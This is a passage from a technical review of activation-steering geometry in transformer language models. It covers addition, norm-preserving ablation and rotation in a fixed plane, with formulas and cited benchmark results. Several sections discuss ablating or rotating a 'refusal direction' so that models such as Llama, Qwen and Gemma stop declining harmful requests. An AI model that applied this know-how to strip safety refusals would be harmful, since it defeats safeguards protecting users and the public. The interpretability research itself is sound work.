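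A larger test makes it less likely that RMSNorm generally reverses the result. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied ten instruction-tuned models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that use RMSNorm. Guda set aside the direction of the predicted next token and a few directions along which prompts differed most, then edited the large remaining part of the activation at a layer about an eighth of the way through the model. One edit scrambled that part's direction while roughly preserving its length, and the other halved its length.

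Scrambling changed the next-token probabilities about 60 times as much as halving did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the models generated text for 84 varied prompts, their output was identical to the unedited version in 6.1 percent of cases after scrambling and 38.8 percent after halving. Scrambling had the larger effect in all ten models.

Scrambling a vector with thousands of entries moves it by about 1.4 times its length, while halving it moves it by 0.5 times. If the divergence grew with the square of the distance, this difference would account for a factor of about eight, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Halving changed the output for about 61 percent of prompts, but not purely through length, because Guda halved only part of each activation, which also changed the direction of the whole activation.

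## What does adding a vector do to an activation's direction and length?

Activation addition changes both the direction and the length of an activation, but it has only one setting, the coefficient α. The size of each change also depends on the activation's original length and how closely it already pointed toward the concept. The same α can therefore turn one token's activation by 45 degrees and another's by less than 6.

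### Length, concept score and remainder

To separate the two effects, Aparin and Gaintseva describe an activation h by its length r, its concept score c, and a unit vector v. The vector v gives the direction of the remainder, which is whatever is left of h after removing the part along the concept direction s. Together they give back the whole activation:

h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) v)

The square root makes the vector in brackets one unit long, by Pythagoras' theorem. In the two-entry drawing, s points east, v points north, and h = (3, 4) = 5 × (0.6, 0.8). In a real model, the remainder contains everything at right angles to the concept direction.

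Adding αs changes only the part along s:

h′ = (rc + α)s + r√(1 − c²) v

The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras gives the new length, and the ratio of the parts gives the new angle θ′ between the activation and s:

‖h′‖ = √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

tan θ′ = r√(1 − c²)/(rc + α)

The second formula holds while rc + α is positive. If that sum is negative, the activation still points away from the concept and θ′ is more than 90 degrees. In either case, the new concept score is (rc + α)/‖h′‖. With α = 2, the activation (3, 4) becomes (5, 4). Its length rises from 5 to 6.4, and its angle to s falls from 53.1 to 38.7 degrees.

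You et al. derive the same length formula and object to the middle term, 2αrc, because it makes the change in length depend on the activation's alignment with the concept as well as on α. The term can be negative, so a positive coefficient can lengthen some tokens' activations while shortening others. For example, if an activation has length 10 and a score of −0.6, adding 6s makes it perpendicular to s and shortens it to 8. Adding 12s instead leaves its length at 10 and changes its score to +0.6.

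### The angle saturates while the length keeps growing

The simplest case is an activation at right angles to the concept, with c = 0. If its length is 10, addition has these effects:

| α | Turn toward s | New concept score | New length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.6° | 0.45 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 45.0° | 0.71 | 14.1 |
| 20 | 63.4° | 0.89 | 22.4 |
| 40 | 76.0° | 0.97 | 41.2 |

Raising α from 0 to 10 turns the activation by 45 degrees. Raising α from 20 to 40 turns it by only 12.5 degrees but adds almost 19 to its length. No coefficient can turn this activation by 90 degrees, because the sum always includes the remainder.

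As α increases, the activation turns at a rate of r√(1 − c²)/‖h′‖² radians per unit of α. In the example, that is 5.7 degrees per unit at the start and about 0.3 degrees per unit at α = 40. The rate falls because the same addition turns a longer activation less, and because more of each addition goes into lengthening the activation as it lines up with s.

At α = 40, the activation is 4.1 times its original length, so a given later update is about 24 percent as large relative to the activation as it would be at the original length. Strong addition therefore points the activation almost directly at the concept and makes it harder for later layers to turn it away again.

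Taimeskhanov and colleagues use the same imbalance to prove that predictions stop depending on the prompt at very large α. Later layers take normalized activations as input, so their total output stays bounded however large the added vector becomes. The predictions therefore approach those the steering vector alone would produce, which is why prediction error levels off at very large α in their experiments.

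### Why one coefficient does not transfer

The angle by which adding a vector turns a perpendicular activation depends on α/r. An α of 10 turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees, but it turns one of length 100 by only 5.7 degrees. Turning the longer activation by 45 degrees takes an α of 100. Because activation length grows nearly fivefold in GPT-2 XL, a vector that turned a typical perpendicular activation by 45 degrees at layer 5 would turn one by about 12 degrees at layer 41.

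Several researchers now report the ratio α/r, or relative strength, which will be called η here. Dividing the earlier formulas by r removes the length from them:

tan θ′ = √(1 − c²)/(c + η)

‖h′‖/r = √(1 + 2cη + η²)

When the relative strength η is 1, the added vector is as long as the activation, so their sum points exactly halfway between them. This halves the activation's angle to the concept, whatever the starting angle, unless the two vectors point in exactly opposite directions and cancel.

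Researchers define r differently. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average activation length at that layer. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also scales the vector to the activation length, so that the same setting can be compared across models of different sizes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses each token's activation length and tries relative strengths from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. When the added vector is perpendicular to the activation, strengths in that range turn the activation by up to 45 degrees and lengthen it by up to 41 percent.

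Whether the vector is scaled to the average activation length or to each token's own length matters most for the first-token outliers. A vector scaled to the average hardly turns them, whereas one scaled to each token turns them as much as any other activation with the same concept score. Outliers can also distort the average. In the earlier example of 99 activations of length 1 and one of length 100, the mean is 1.99, so a relative strength of 0.5 would add a vector about as long as a typical activation, instead of half as long.

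Relative strength makes settings comparable, but a setting that suits one case may not suit another. Raj still chose a layer and a coefficient separately for each behaviour in each of four models. One reason is that the formulas still depend on the starting score c, even after r drops out.

Within a single layer, an activation's starting score can affect its final score more than its length does. If α = 10 and two activations perpendicular to the steering vector have lengths of 9 and 11, a spread typical of the generated tokens in the Llama and Qwen chat models, their final scores are 0.74 and 0.67. If both instead have length 10 but start with scores of −0.3 and 0.3, they end at 0.59 and 0.81, about three times as far apart.

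Aparin and Gaintseva observed such a spread in real models. When they adjusted α until the average concept score reached a chosen target, individual tokens still had widely different scores. They also had to search much more widely for the right α in Gemma than in the other models.

### Choosing the coefficient for a target score

The spread disappears if each token gets its own coefficient. Call the target score g. The steered activation has this score when its part along s and its remainder are in the ratio g to √(1 − g²):

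(rc + α)/(r√(1 − c²)) = g/√(1 − g²)

Solving for α gives the formula that Aparin and Gaintseva use for what they call matched CAA:

α = r(g√(1 − c²)/√(1 − g²) − c)

The new length follows without further algebra. Addition leaves the remainder alone, so its size must be the same before and after: r√(1 − c²) = ‖h′‖√(1 − g²). Hence

‖h′‖/r = √(1 − c²)/√(1 − g²)

For an activation that starts at right angles to the concept, the cost of each target is:

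| Target score g | Turn | Coefficient as a multiple of r | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 0.31 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 30.0° | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| 0.9 | 64.2° | 2.06 | 2.29 |

Addition lengthens the activation only modestly up to a score of 0.5. Beyond that, the length rises steeply, and a score of exactly 1 would require an infinite coefficient. Aparin and Gaintseva tested targets from 0.1 to 0.7 and also found little lengthening at low targets and much more at 0.7.

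The sign of the starting score c affects the coefficient α but not the ratio of the new length to the old. Reaching 0.7 takes an α of 1.24r from −0.3 but only 0.64r from +0.3. Both activations end up 1.34 times as long, because the length ratio depends on c only through c². If the target is closer to zero than the starting score, the activation gets shorter. A target of zero gives α = −rc, which is directional ablation.

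### Restoring the length turns addition into rotation

Suppose we add αs and then rescale the result to the original length r. The activation has stayed in the plane that contains h and s, and its length is unchanged, so the net effect is a rotation in that plane. If the addition brought the score to g, the result is

h″ = r(g s + √(1 − g²) v)

In the drawing, adding 2s to (3, 4) gives (5, 4), and rescaling that to length 5 gives (3.90, 3.12). Rotating (3, 4) toward s by 14.5 degrees gives the same point. Aparin and Gaintseva's version of Spherical Steering rotates each activation to a target score. They note that matched addition followed by rescaling is exactly equivalent, so they did not test it as a separate method.

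The equivalence weakens the intuitive argument that rotation better preserves the rest of the activation. Raising a perpendicular activation's score to 0.7 by addition leaves the remainder at full size and increases the total length by 40 percent. Doing so by rotation keeps the total length fixed and shrinks the remainder by 29 percent. Both edits produce the same ratio of concept to remainder, so the next attention block receives the same normalized copy, apart from the effect of the tiny constant ε. The results begin to differ only when that block adds its output to activations of different lengths.

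Vu and Nguyen use this geometry to argue that addition is a special case of steering by rotation. Their derivation assumes that lengths are fixed. They also point out that addition can only reach a range of less than 180 degrees. A positive α moves the activation toward s and a negative α moves it toward −s, but it never reaches either one, so addition covers only the half of the circle between them. A rotation can continue past s, where the remainder points along −v.

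The argument also depends on the plane of rotation. Addition moves each activation in the plane that contains that activation and s, so the plane differs from token to token. Vu and Nguyen's method uses one fixed plane for all tokens. Most activations do not lie in that plane, so adding s and then restoring the length generally gives a different result from their method.

Even when addition and rotation use the same plane, a single global setting for each method distributes the steering differently across activations. The table compares the final scores of four activations after adding 10s, after rotating by 45 degrees toward s, and after rotating to a target score of 0.71. All three edits give the same final score for the activation in the top row.

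| Starting length and score | Add 10s | Rotate by 45° | Rotate to 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, score 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 20, score 0 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 10, score −0.5 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| 10, score 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Rotating by a fixed angle removes the effect of length, but in this example it leaves a wider gap than addition does between activations that started with different scores. Addition narrows the gap because it turns the activation furthest from the concept the most. The one that starts at −0.5 turns 60 degrees, while the one at 0.5 turns 30. Rescaling the activations after addition would not change any score in the table. If an experiment compares addition with rotation at the same average strength, its results may therefore reflect differences in how far each token's activation turns, as well as the effect of preserving length.

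### Small steps on a sphere

A small patch of a sphere is nearly flat, which is why a city map can ignore the curvature of the Earth. In steering, the tangent plane at an activation h is the flat surface that touches the sphere at h, and it contains all the steps at right angles to h. A short step along this plane ends almost exactly where a step of the same length along the sphere would.

Let x be the length of a perpendicular step divided by r. Walking that distance along the sphere turns the activation by x radians and keeps its length. Adding the step in a straight line turns it by arctan x and multiplies its length by √(1 + x²). For small x,

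arctan x ≈ x − x³/3

√(1 + x²) ≈ 1 + x²/2

Neither error has a term proportional to x, so the two edits agree to first order. Halving a small step cuts the error in length to about a quarter and the error in angle to about an eighth.

| Step as a fraction of r | Turn by addition | Turn by rotation | Length ratio after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 1.005 |
| 0.3 | 16.7° | 17.2° | 1.04 |
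| 0.5 | 26.6° | 28.6° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45.0° | 57.3° | 1.41 |
| 2 | 63.4° | 114.6° | 2.24 |

Rescaling after the step removes the error in length, leaving only the cubic error in angle. A retraction is a rule that converts tangent steps into points on a curved surface and agrees with shortest-path motion to first order. *Statistical models and probabilistic methods on Riemannian manifolds* (2021) explains that the agreement is closer on the sphere because the arctangent series has only odd powers, and so no x² term. *Convergence Analysis of Riemannian Stochastic Approximation Schemes* (2020) recommends the rescaled step for numerical stability because it requires no sines or cosines.

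Zhang and colleagues place both rules in one family for their sphere-based models. A step of relative size x turns the activation by p·arctan(x/p), where the designer chooses the positive number p. Setting p = 1 gives addition followed by rescaling, and as p grows the rule approaches rotation by exactly x radians. They prove that all rules in the family agree up to second order in x, so the choice of p matters only for larger steps.

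The concept direction is usually not at right angles to h, and in that case a small addition matches rotation to first order in direction but not in length. The addition ηr·s has a part perpendicular to h that turns the activation by about η√(1 − c²) radians, as the matching rotation would, and a part along h that multiplies its length by about 1 + ηc. With c = 0.3 and η = 0.1, the activation turns by 5.3 degrees and becomes 3.4 percent longer, compared with 0.5 percent longer if c were zero.

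*ORBIT* (2026) describes activation addition at fixed length as an approximate small-angle case of rotation. It is approximate because it treats the coefficient as an angle. Adding a vector and then restoring the activation's original length produces an exact rotation at any strength, but when the coefficient is large, the angle of rotation is smaller than the coefficient.

Addition and rotation have nearly the same effect at some strengths used in practice. Raj used a relative strength of 0.20 to test whether steering one behaviour also changed others. At that strength, addition turns a typical activation perpendicular to the steering vector by 11.3 degrees and makes it only 2 percent longer, while rotation turns it by 11.5 degrees. At a relative strength of 1, the top of the range in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, the two turns differ by 12 degrees and addition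 makes the activation 41 percent longer.

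## What changes when a direction is removed but the length is kept?

Directional ablation shortens an activation because it removes the component along the concept direction. Norm-preserving ablation removes the same component, then rescales the rest to the original length. The idea spread in late 2025 through work on removing refusal from open-weight models by editing their weights, but the geometry is the same for any concept direction.

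### The shrinkage formula

As before, write the activation as h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) v), with length r, concept score c and remainder direction v. Ablation deletes the part along s:

h′ = r√(1 − c²) v

Since v has length one, the new length is r√(1 − c²). Dividing by √(1 − c²) restores the original length:

h″ = r v

In the two-entry drawing, restoring the length moves the ablated activation from (0, 4) to (0, 5). The cost depends only on the size of the score, not its sign:

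| Score before ablation (±) | Length lost | Factor that restores it | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.005 | 5.7° |
| 0.2 | 2.0% | 1.02 | 11.5° |
| 0.4 | 8.3% | 1.09 | 23.6° |
| 0.6 | 20% | 1.25 | 36.9° |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.67 | 53.1° |

For small scores the loss is about c²/2, so it stays minor unless the activation points strongly toward or away from the concept. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) measured an average score of −0.28 between a refusal direction and the last-layer activations of Llama 3.2 3B on ordinary instructions. Ablation shortens an activation with that score by 4 percent.

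The restored activation has the same length as h, lies in the plane that contains h and s, and is at right angles to s. Norm-preserving ablation is therefore a rotation to 90 degrees from the concept direction, which is how Vu and Nguyen describe it. The size of the rotation depends on the activation's score. An activation with a score of 0.6 turns 36.9 degrees away from the concept, and one with a score of −0.6 turns 36.9 degrees toward it. Setting the target score to zero in the rotation formula that Aparin and Gaintseva use gives the same operation, but they tested no target below 0.1.

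Restoring the length also enlarges every component at right angles to s, by 25 percent when the score was 0.6, whereas plain ablation leaves those components unchanged.

### What later layers receive

The next attention block or MLP receives the same normalized vector whether or not the experimenter restores the length after ablation. In that vector, the remaining components are larger than they would have been without ablation.

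The two versions have different effects only when the block adds its output, because the same output turns a longer activation less. For example, plain ablation shortens an activation of length 10 with a score of 0.6 to length 8, and a perpendicular update of length 5 then turns it by 32.0 degrees. If the length is restored to 10, the same update turns it by 26.6 degrees. With a score of 0.2, the turns are 27.0 and 26.6 degrees, a difference that would be hard to detect.

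Later layers can also add the concept back. In this example, if a later layer adds 2s to the ablated activation, the concept score rises to 0.24 without length restoration and to 0.20 with it, so slightly less of the concept returns when the length is restored.

Some experimenters ablate at every layer, and if they restore the length each time, the rescaling compounds. If each of 30 layers writes back enough of the concept to bring the score to 0.2, the content that was in the stream before the first edit ends up about 1.8 times as large, while the last layer's contribution grows by only 2 percent. Plain ablation does not shift the balance between old and new content in this way.

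### Is zero a neutral value?

Both versions set the component along s to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that this treats a component of zero as the absence of the concept. Typical activations often lie far from the origin, and a model may normally show some of the behaviour.

Suppose that negative film reviews have an average component of 2 along a sentiment direction and positive ones an average of 6. Both averages lie on the same side of zero, so ablation pushes every review below the average negative one. Marshall and colleagues' alternative is to move the component to the average for texts without the concept. If μ is the mean activation of those texts, the edit is

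h′ = h − (s·h)s + (s·μ)s

For a positive review with an activation of length 10, treating negative reviews as the texts without the concept, the options are:

| Edit | Component along s | Length | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Ablate to zero | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Ablate to zero, restore length | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Ablate to the mean | 2 | 8.2 | 0.24 |
| Ablate to the mean, restore length | 2.4 | 10 | 0.24 |

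Either constant gives every review the same component along s, which erases the difference between the two groups in that direction. The choice of constant still affects where the activations end up, and restoring their length cannot correct a bad choice. A rotation can work like mean ablation if its target is the neutral group's typical score instead of zero.

Whether zero is a sensible value can depend on the layer. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) projected activations for harmful and harmless requests onto one refusal direction in Qwen 2.5 7B. In early layers, both groups lay near zero and overlapped. In the middle layers, their averages had opposite signs, so zero fell between them. At layers where both averages have the same sign, zero is not between them.

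*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) gives a clear example of a component that should not be zero. In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, the average activation is about a third to two-fifths as long as a typical activation, and the MLPs use it as a constant that keeps most of their units switched off. When Tuomi removed the component along this average at layer 10, strong unit activity rose about ninefold. The next-token probabilities shifted by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.52, compared with 0.02 when Tuomi subtracted equally large amounts along a random direction. Removing the component at layer 6 alone produced a divergence of 1.43, even though later layers gradually rebuilt it. Removing it at every measured layer from 6 onward raised the divergence to 4.38.

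A concept direction can overlap with the average activation, in which case ablating the concept also removes part of that average. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo attribute much of ablation's unintended effect on ordinary text to this overlap.

The evidence that the mean is better than zero is mixed. Marshall and colleagues tested refusal steering in ten models, and in one of them ablation to zero produced nonsense while ablation to the mean gave coherent text, but that model was a recurrent network, not a transformer. But when Dang and Ngo compared edited and unedited answers to harmless instructions in eight transformers, the only clear loss of quality came from ablation to the mean in Gemma 2 9B, where a judge model preferred the unedited answer 28 percent of the time and the edited one 4.5 percent. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) also found that,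 in small image classifiers, setting features to zero did less damage than setting them to their means. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead optimizes the replacement value, though it replaces the outputs of whole model components, not single directions.

### How much harm comes from shrinkage?

Plain ablation lets activations shrink, so if shrinkage were very harmful, plain ablation should damage a model's general abilities. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo ablated a refusal direction in eight instruction-tuned models and ran five benchmarks of 100 questions each, covering science, mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and common sense. These are the average scores:

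| Model | No steering | Plain ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 73.2% | 72.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 59.2% | 55.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 59.0% |

Of the 40 scores, 34 stayed within 5 points of the baseline, and the average change was a loss of 1.1 points. A score near 50 percent on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so most of these changes could be noise. The largest average loss on any benchmark was 2.5 points, in mathematics. Even if shrinkage caused all the loss, restoring the length could recover only about one point on average.

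Benchmarks can miss other kinds of damage. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo ablated refusal directions after the last layer of eight models, and scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU moved by at most 0.7 points. But in Gemma 2 2B, plain ablation substantially changed 88 percent of free-form answers to harmless instructions. A multiple-choice score depends only on which of four letters the model ranks highest, and that can stay the same even when most of the prose changes. Most of the changed answers were not clearly worse, but in a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, plain ablation caused repetitive, degenerate text on half of the prompts.

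Shrinkage cannot explain either result. Length no longer affects the prediction after the last layer, so restoring the length there would have produced the same text. Dang and Ngo attribute the repetition to the size of the ablation's effect on the vocabulary scores, which pushes the same few tokens to the top at every step.

Tuomi tested the role of length in the middle of a model. Removing the average component shortens a typical activation in Phi-2 by roughly 6 to 10 percent, and normalization then enlarges everything that remains. To separate this rescaling from the loss of the component itself, Tuomi moved the component at layer 10 onto a random direction, which kept the total length about the same. The divergence was 0.48, almost as high as the 0.52 from removing the component. Moving it onto the average direction from layer 18, which is very similar to the one at layer 10, reduced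 the divergence to 0.004. Nearly all of the damage came from losing that particular direction.

### Tests on sentiment, emotion and language

Direct comparisons of plain and norm-preserving ablation on such concepts are hard to find, and the sentiment experiments use plain ablation. In the film-review test described earlier, ablating the sentiment direction also cut the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" by 71 percent. When Tigges and colleagues ablated it only at commas, accuracy still fell by 18 percent. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that in three Llama and Qwen models, ablating a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion made sentiment much harder to read out than ablating random directions did.

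Ablating a random direction is a weak control for shrinkage. In a model with 2,560 entries per activation, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with an activation, so ablating it removes about 0.02 percent of the length. Comparing this with ablating the sentiment direction shows that the sentiment direction matters, but not whether any of the effect comes from the shorter activation.

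A better control is to hold the normalization scale fixed during the edit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this in GPT-2 small, in a study of attention heads that take over when others are removed. It records each LayerNorm's scale in an intact run and reuses it after the ablation. With the scales fixed, the method's accuracy at identifying the backup heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so rescaling had not created the effect. The same control would suit experiments that remove a concept direction.

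Ablation may also fail to remove a concept, whether or not the length is kept. Dang and Ngo ablated directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear after the last layer, and a judge's rating of the emotion in the text changed by only 2.9 points on average. With a corrected version of the directions, ablation at three times full strength, which reverses the component's sign, removed 60 percent of the emotion's words but lowered the rating by only 19 points. The models could still convey the mood in other words.

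The closest test for language adds vectors instead of only removing a direction. In *ReCoVeR the Target Language*, Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tried to stop models from answering in the wrong language. They added a vector for the desired language, subtracted one for the prompt's language when the two differed, and made restoring the original length optional. Tuning on 600 translated prompts selected restoration in eight of nine configurations across Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. With restoration on, the share of lines in the requested language rose from 91.0 to 97.9 percent when Llama 3.1 8B had to answer in a language other than the prompt's. The researchers tuned the strength at the same time and edited every layer, where changes in length can build up, so the tuning result is only indirect evidence for restoring the length after a single ablation.

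## How does rotation in a fixed plane work, and what have its tests found?

Norm-preserving ablation turns every activation to 90 degrees from the concept direction. Angular Steering, which Vu and Nguyen presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, lets the user choose any angle from 0 to 360 degrees. It rotates activations in one steering plane, the same one for every token and layer. That plane contains only part of a typical activation, so the whole activation turns less than the part in the plane.

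### Building the steering plane

The plane has two perpendicular axes of length one, b₁ and b₂, and b₁ is the concept direction. To find it, Vu and Nguyen record the activation at the last token of each prompt after every normalization step that precedes an attention or MLP block, which gives 56 points in a 28-layer model. They take the difference of means at each point and drop the final one, where the signal spikes just before the model produces a token. From the remaining candidates, they choose the one with the highest average cosine similarity to the others and scale it to length one.

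The axis b₂ comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Vu and Nguyen apply it to the candidate directions, take the top component q, and keep only the part of q at right angles to b₁:

b₂ = (q − (q·b₁)b₁) / ‖q − (q·b₁)b₁‖

The plane therefore contains the concept direction and, roughly, the main way in which that direction drifts from layer to layer.

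Vu and Nguyen use a fixed plane because the plane that addition uses, through each activation and the concept direction, may contain other strong features of the activation, and because computing a new rotation for every token takes time. They also cite earlier evidence that layers share concept directions, which would make one plane suitable for all layers. With a fixed plane, the software can do much of the arithmetic in advance, and their version slowed text generation by less than 4 percent. They describe their choice of plane as a heuristic that may not suit every behaviour or model.

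### Rotating by an angle and rotating to an angle

In the earlier drawing, b₁ points east and b₂ points north. We can add a third entry for everything outside the plane. The activation h = (3, 4, 12) has length 13. Its part in the plane, h_P = (3, 4, 0), has length 5 and makes an angle of 53.1 degrees with b₁.

Rotation by an offset φ turns h_P through φ degrees, wherever it starts. Rotation to a target θ moves h_P to a fixed position on its circle:

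h′ = h − h_P + ‖h_P‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

Both operations leave the third entry alone, and both keep the length of h_P, so by Pythagoras the total length stays at 13.

Rotating activations to a target angle erases the difference in direction between tokens within the plane, while rotating them by an offset preserves it. Suppose two tokens have the activations (3, 4, 12) and (4, −3, 12). Rotating both by −53.1 degrees gives (5, 0, 12) and (0, −5, 12), which are as far apart as before. Rotating both to 0 degrees gives (5, 0, 12) twice.

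Vu and Nguyen use target angles in their experiments. Their adaptive variant rotates an activation only if its component along b₁ is positive. In the models they examined, activations with and without the concept usually had components of opposite sign, so this condition leaves most activations without the concept unchanged. It also prevents the adaptive variant from turning an activation toward b₁ if the activation points away from it.

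### The rotation edits the normalized copy

Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation immediately after each normalization step, before attention or the MLP. In the layer equations, this changes Norm(h) but not h, the residual stream. The rotation affects the residual stream only through the update that each block computes from the rotated copy. The next block uses a new copy of the stream, which needs its own rotation. The method does not keep the length of the residual stream constant.

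Preserving length has a more direct purpose at this point in the model, because no normalization comes between an edited copy and the block that receives it. Adding a vector here, unlike in the residual stream, would give the block an input of unusual size, which rotation avoids.

The rotation also comes after the gain. The copies already differ somewhat in length by then, and each one keeps its own length.

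### How far does the whole activation turn?

Let p be the share of an activation's length that lies in the steering plane, so that ‖h_P‖ = p‖h‖. The squared length inside the plane is p²‖h‖², and the squared length outside it is (1 − p²)‖h‖². A rotation turns the inside part by the plane angle f and leaves the outside part where it was. The dot product of the old and new activations is therefore

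h·h′ = p²‖h‖² cos f + (1 − p²)‖h‖²

Dividing by ‖h‖² gives the cosine of ω, the angle through which the whole activation turns:

cos ω = 1 − p²(1 − cos f)

The whole activation turns by f only if it lies entirely in the plane. For smaller values of p, it turns by much less:

| Share of length in the plane (p) | f = 30° | f = 90° | f = 180° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0° | 8.1° | 11.5° |
| 0.3 | 8.9° | 24.5° | 34.9° |
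| 0.6 | 17.9° | 50.2° | 73.7° |
| 1 | 30° | 90° | 180° |

A value of 0.3 is plausible for p. The plane contains the concept direction, so p can't be smaller than the absolute value of the concept score, and Dang and Ngo found an average score of −0.28 for refusal in Llama 3.2 3B. With p = 0.3, a half-turn in the plane moves the activation by only 35 degrees, and a 10-degree step moves it by 3 degrees.

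The share p also limits how strongly the method can express a concept. After rotation to a target angle θ, the concept score is p cos θ, which cannot exceed p. With the same target angle of 0 degrees, a token with p = 0.1 scores 0.1 and a token with p = 0.5 scores 0.5. A bounded angle is easier to search over than an unbounded coefficient, but the angle alone doesn't determine the strength of the concept at each token.

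### Steering refusal and emotion around the circle

Vu and Nguyen tested the method mainly on refusal, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests. They built the plane from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, then tested control of refusal on 104 other harmful instructions. The models were Qwen 2.5 at 3B, 7B and 14B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used the adaptive variant at 36 target angles, 10 degrees apart.

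Behaviour changed gradually around the circle. Every model had an arc in which it mostly refused and an opposite arc in which it refused less. In five of the six models, a judge model found a progression from refusal through tactful redirection to compliance. Gemma 2 9B followed the same trend but had the weakest response. Small turns of the whole activation may partly explain why the change was gradual.

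A second test used emotions and ordinary instructions. With a plane for sadness and happiness, an emotion classifier's happiness score was low at 0 degrees, rose gradually until 140, and fell between 290 and 310. At 0 degrees, the model answered "How are you feeling today" with "nothing left to feel anymore. just numb." At 230 degrees, it described itself as full of joy. Rotating in a plane for anger and calm also produced gradual changes.

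The happiness result suggests that b₂ affects the output too. If only the component along b₁ mattered, angles equally far from 180 degrees, such as 140 and 220, would give the same score because their cosines are equal. Instead, the score rose over 140 degrees of rotation and fell over only about 20.

### Side effects on benchmarks and fluency

Steering refusal had little effect on most general abilities. At every angle, Vu and Nguyen ran six benchmarks of 100 questions each on science, mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and common sense. Scores stayed near their unsteered values in most models and sometimes rose. The main exception was Qwen 2.5 3B, which lost accuracy on all six benchmarks across about a third of the circle. Some of the loss on the mathematics benchmark occurred because the model often gave the right number in a format that the strict scoring rule did not accept.

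Without the adaptive rule, the 7B to 14B models wrote coherent text at every rotation angle, but both 3B models often did not. Llama 3.2 3B produced refusal phrases in various languages, and Qwen 2.5 3B produced them mainly in Chinese, although the prompts were in English. Vu and Nguyen suspect that several features share the same plane in small models. The adaptive rule made perplexity lower and steadier. It rotates fewer activations, so some of that benefit may come from steering less.

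Vu and Nguyen measured perplexity by having the unsteered model score the steered text. Perplexity is only a rough measure of fluency. On the same test prompts, the unsteered Llama models' own answers had a perplexity of about 15, compared with 2.2 for Gemma's, but this doesn't mean that Gemma writes seven times as fluently. With adaptive steering, perplexity fell below the unsteered level as the models stopped refusing. They take this as a sign that safety training hides harmful continuations without making them improbable. However, refusals and long answers are different kinds of text, so the drop is weak evidence about whether steering improved fluency.

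### Do random planes provide a fair control?

When Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a plane made of two random directions, refusal barely changed in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen 2.5 3B, refusal changed erratically and the text was often incoherent.

A random plane is a weak control for the same reason that a random direction is weak in ablation experiments. When activations have 4,096 entries, a random plane typically contains about 2 percent of an activation's length. By the formula above, even a 180-degree rotation in that plane turns the whole activation by only 2.5 degrees. The lack of effect could therefore come from the small turn as well as from the plane having no particular meaning. Choosing the random plane's angle to match the whole-vector turn would not help, because no angle in such a plane turns the activation by more than 2.5 degrees.

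The other, more informative control used a plane made of the concept direction and one random direction. Most models became harder to control, and their behavior changed less smoothly. Qwen 2.5 7B still responded well, while in Llama 3.2 3B the refusal arc moved to a different part of the circle. The axis b₂ therefore contributes to control in most models, but at least one can be steered well without it.

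### A fixed plane compared with a plane through each activation

Vu and Nguyen also compared their fixed plane with the plane through each activation and the concept direction, using the adaptive variant for both. The numbers below are perplexities across the steering circle.

| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane: mean (highest) | Activation's own plane: mean (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.6 | 2.9 (4.0) | 5.6 (56.7) |
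| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 (2.7) | 4.8 (33.5) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.2 | 3.2 (6.0) | 3.6 (13.0) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0 | 8.8 (17.2) | 3.7 (33.7) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 (15.7) | 15.3 (62.2) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 (2.3) | 8.3 (35.1) |

Rotation in the fixed plane preserved benchmark scores at most angles, whereas rotation in the activation's own plane sharply reduced them except near 90 degrees. Vu and Nguyen conclude that the fixed plane isolates the concept better.

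The comparison changes the size of the turn as well as the plane. An activation lies entirely in its own plane, so p = 1 and it turns by the full plane angle. With v as the unit vector for the remainder, rotation to θ in that plane gives

h′ = r(cos θ · s + sin θ · v)

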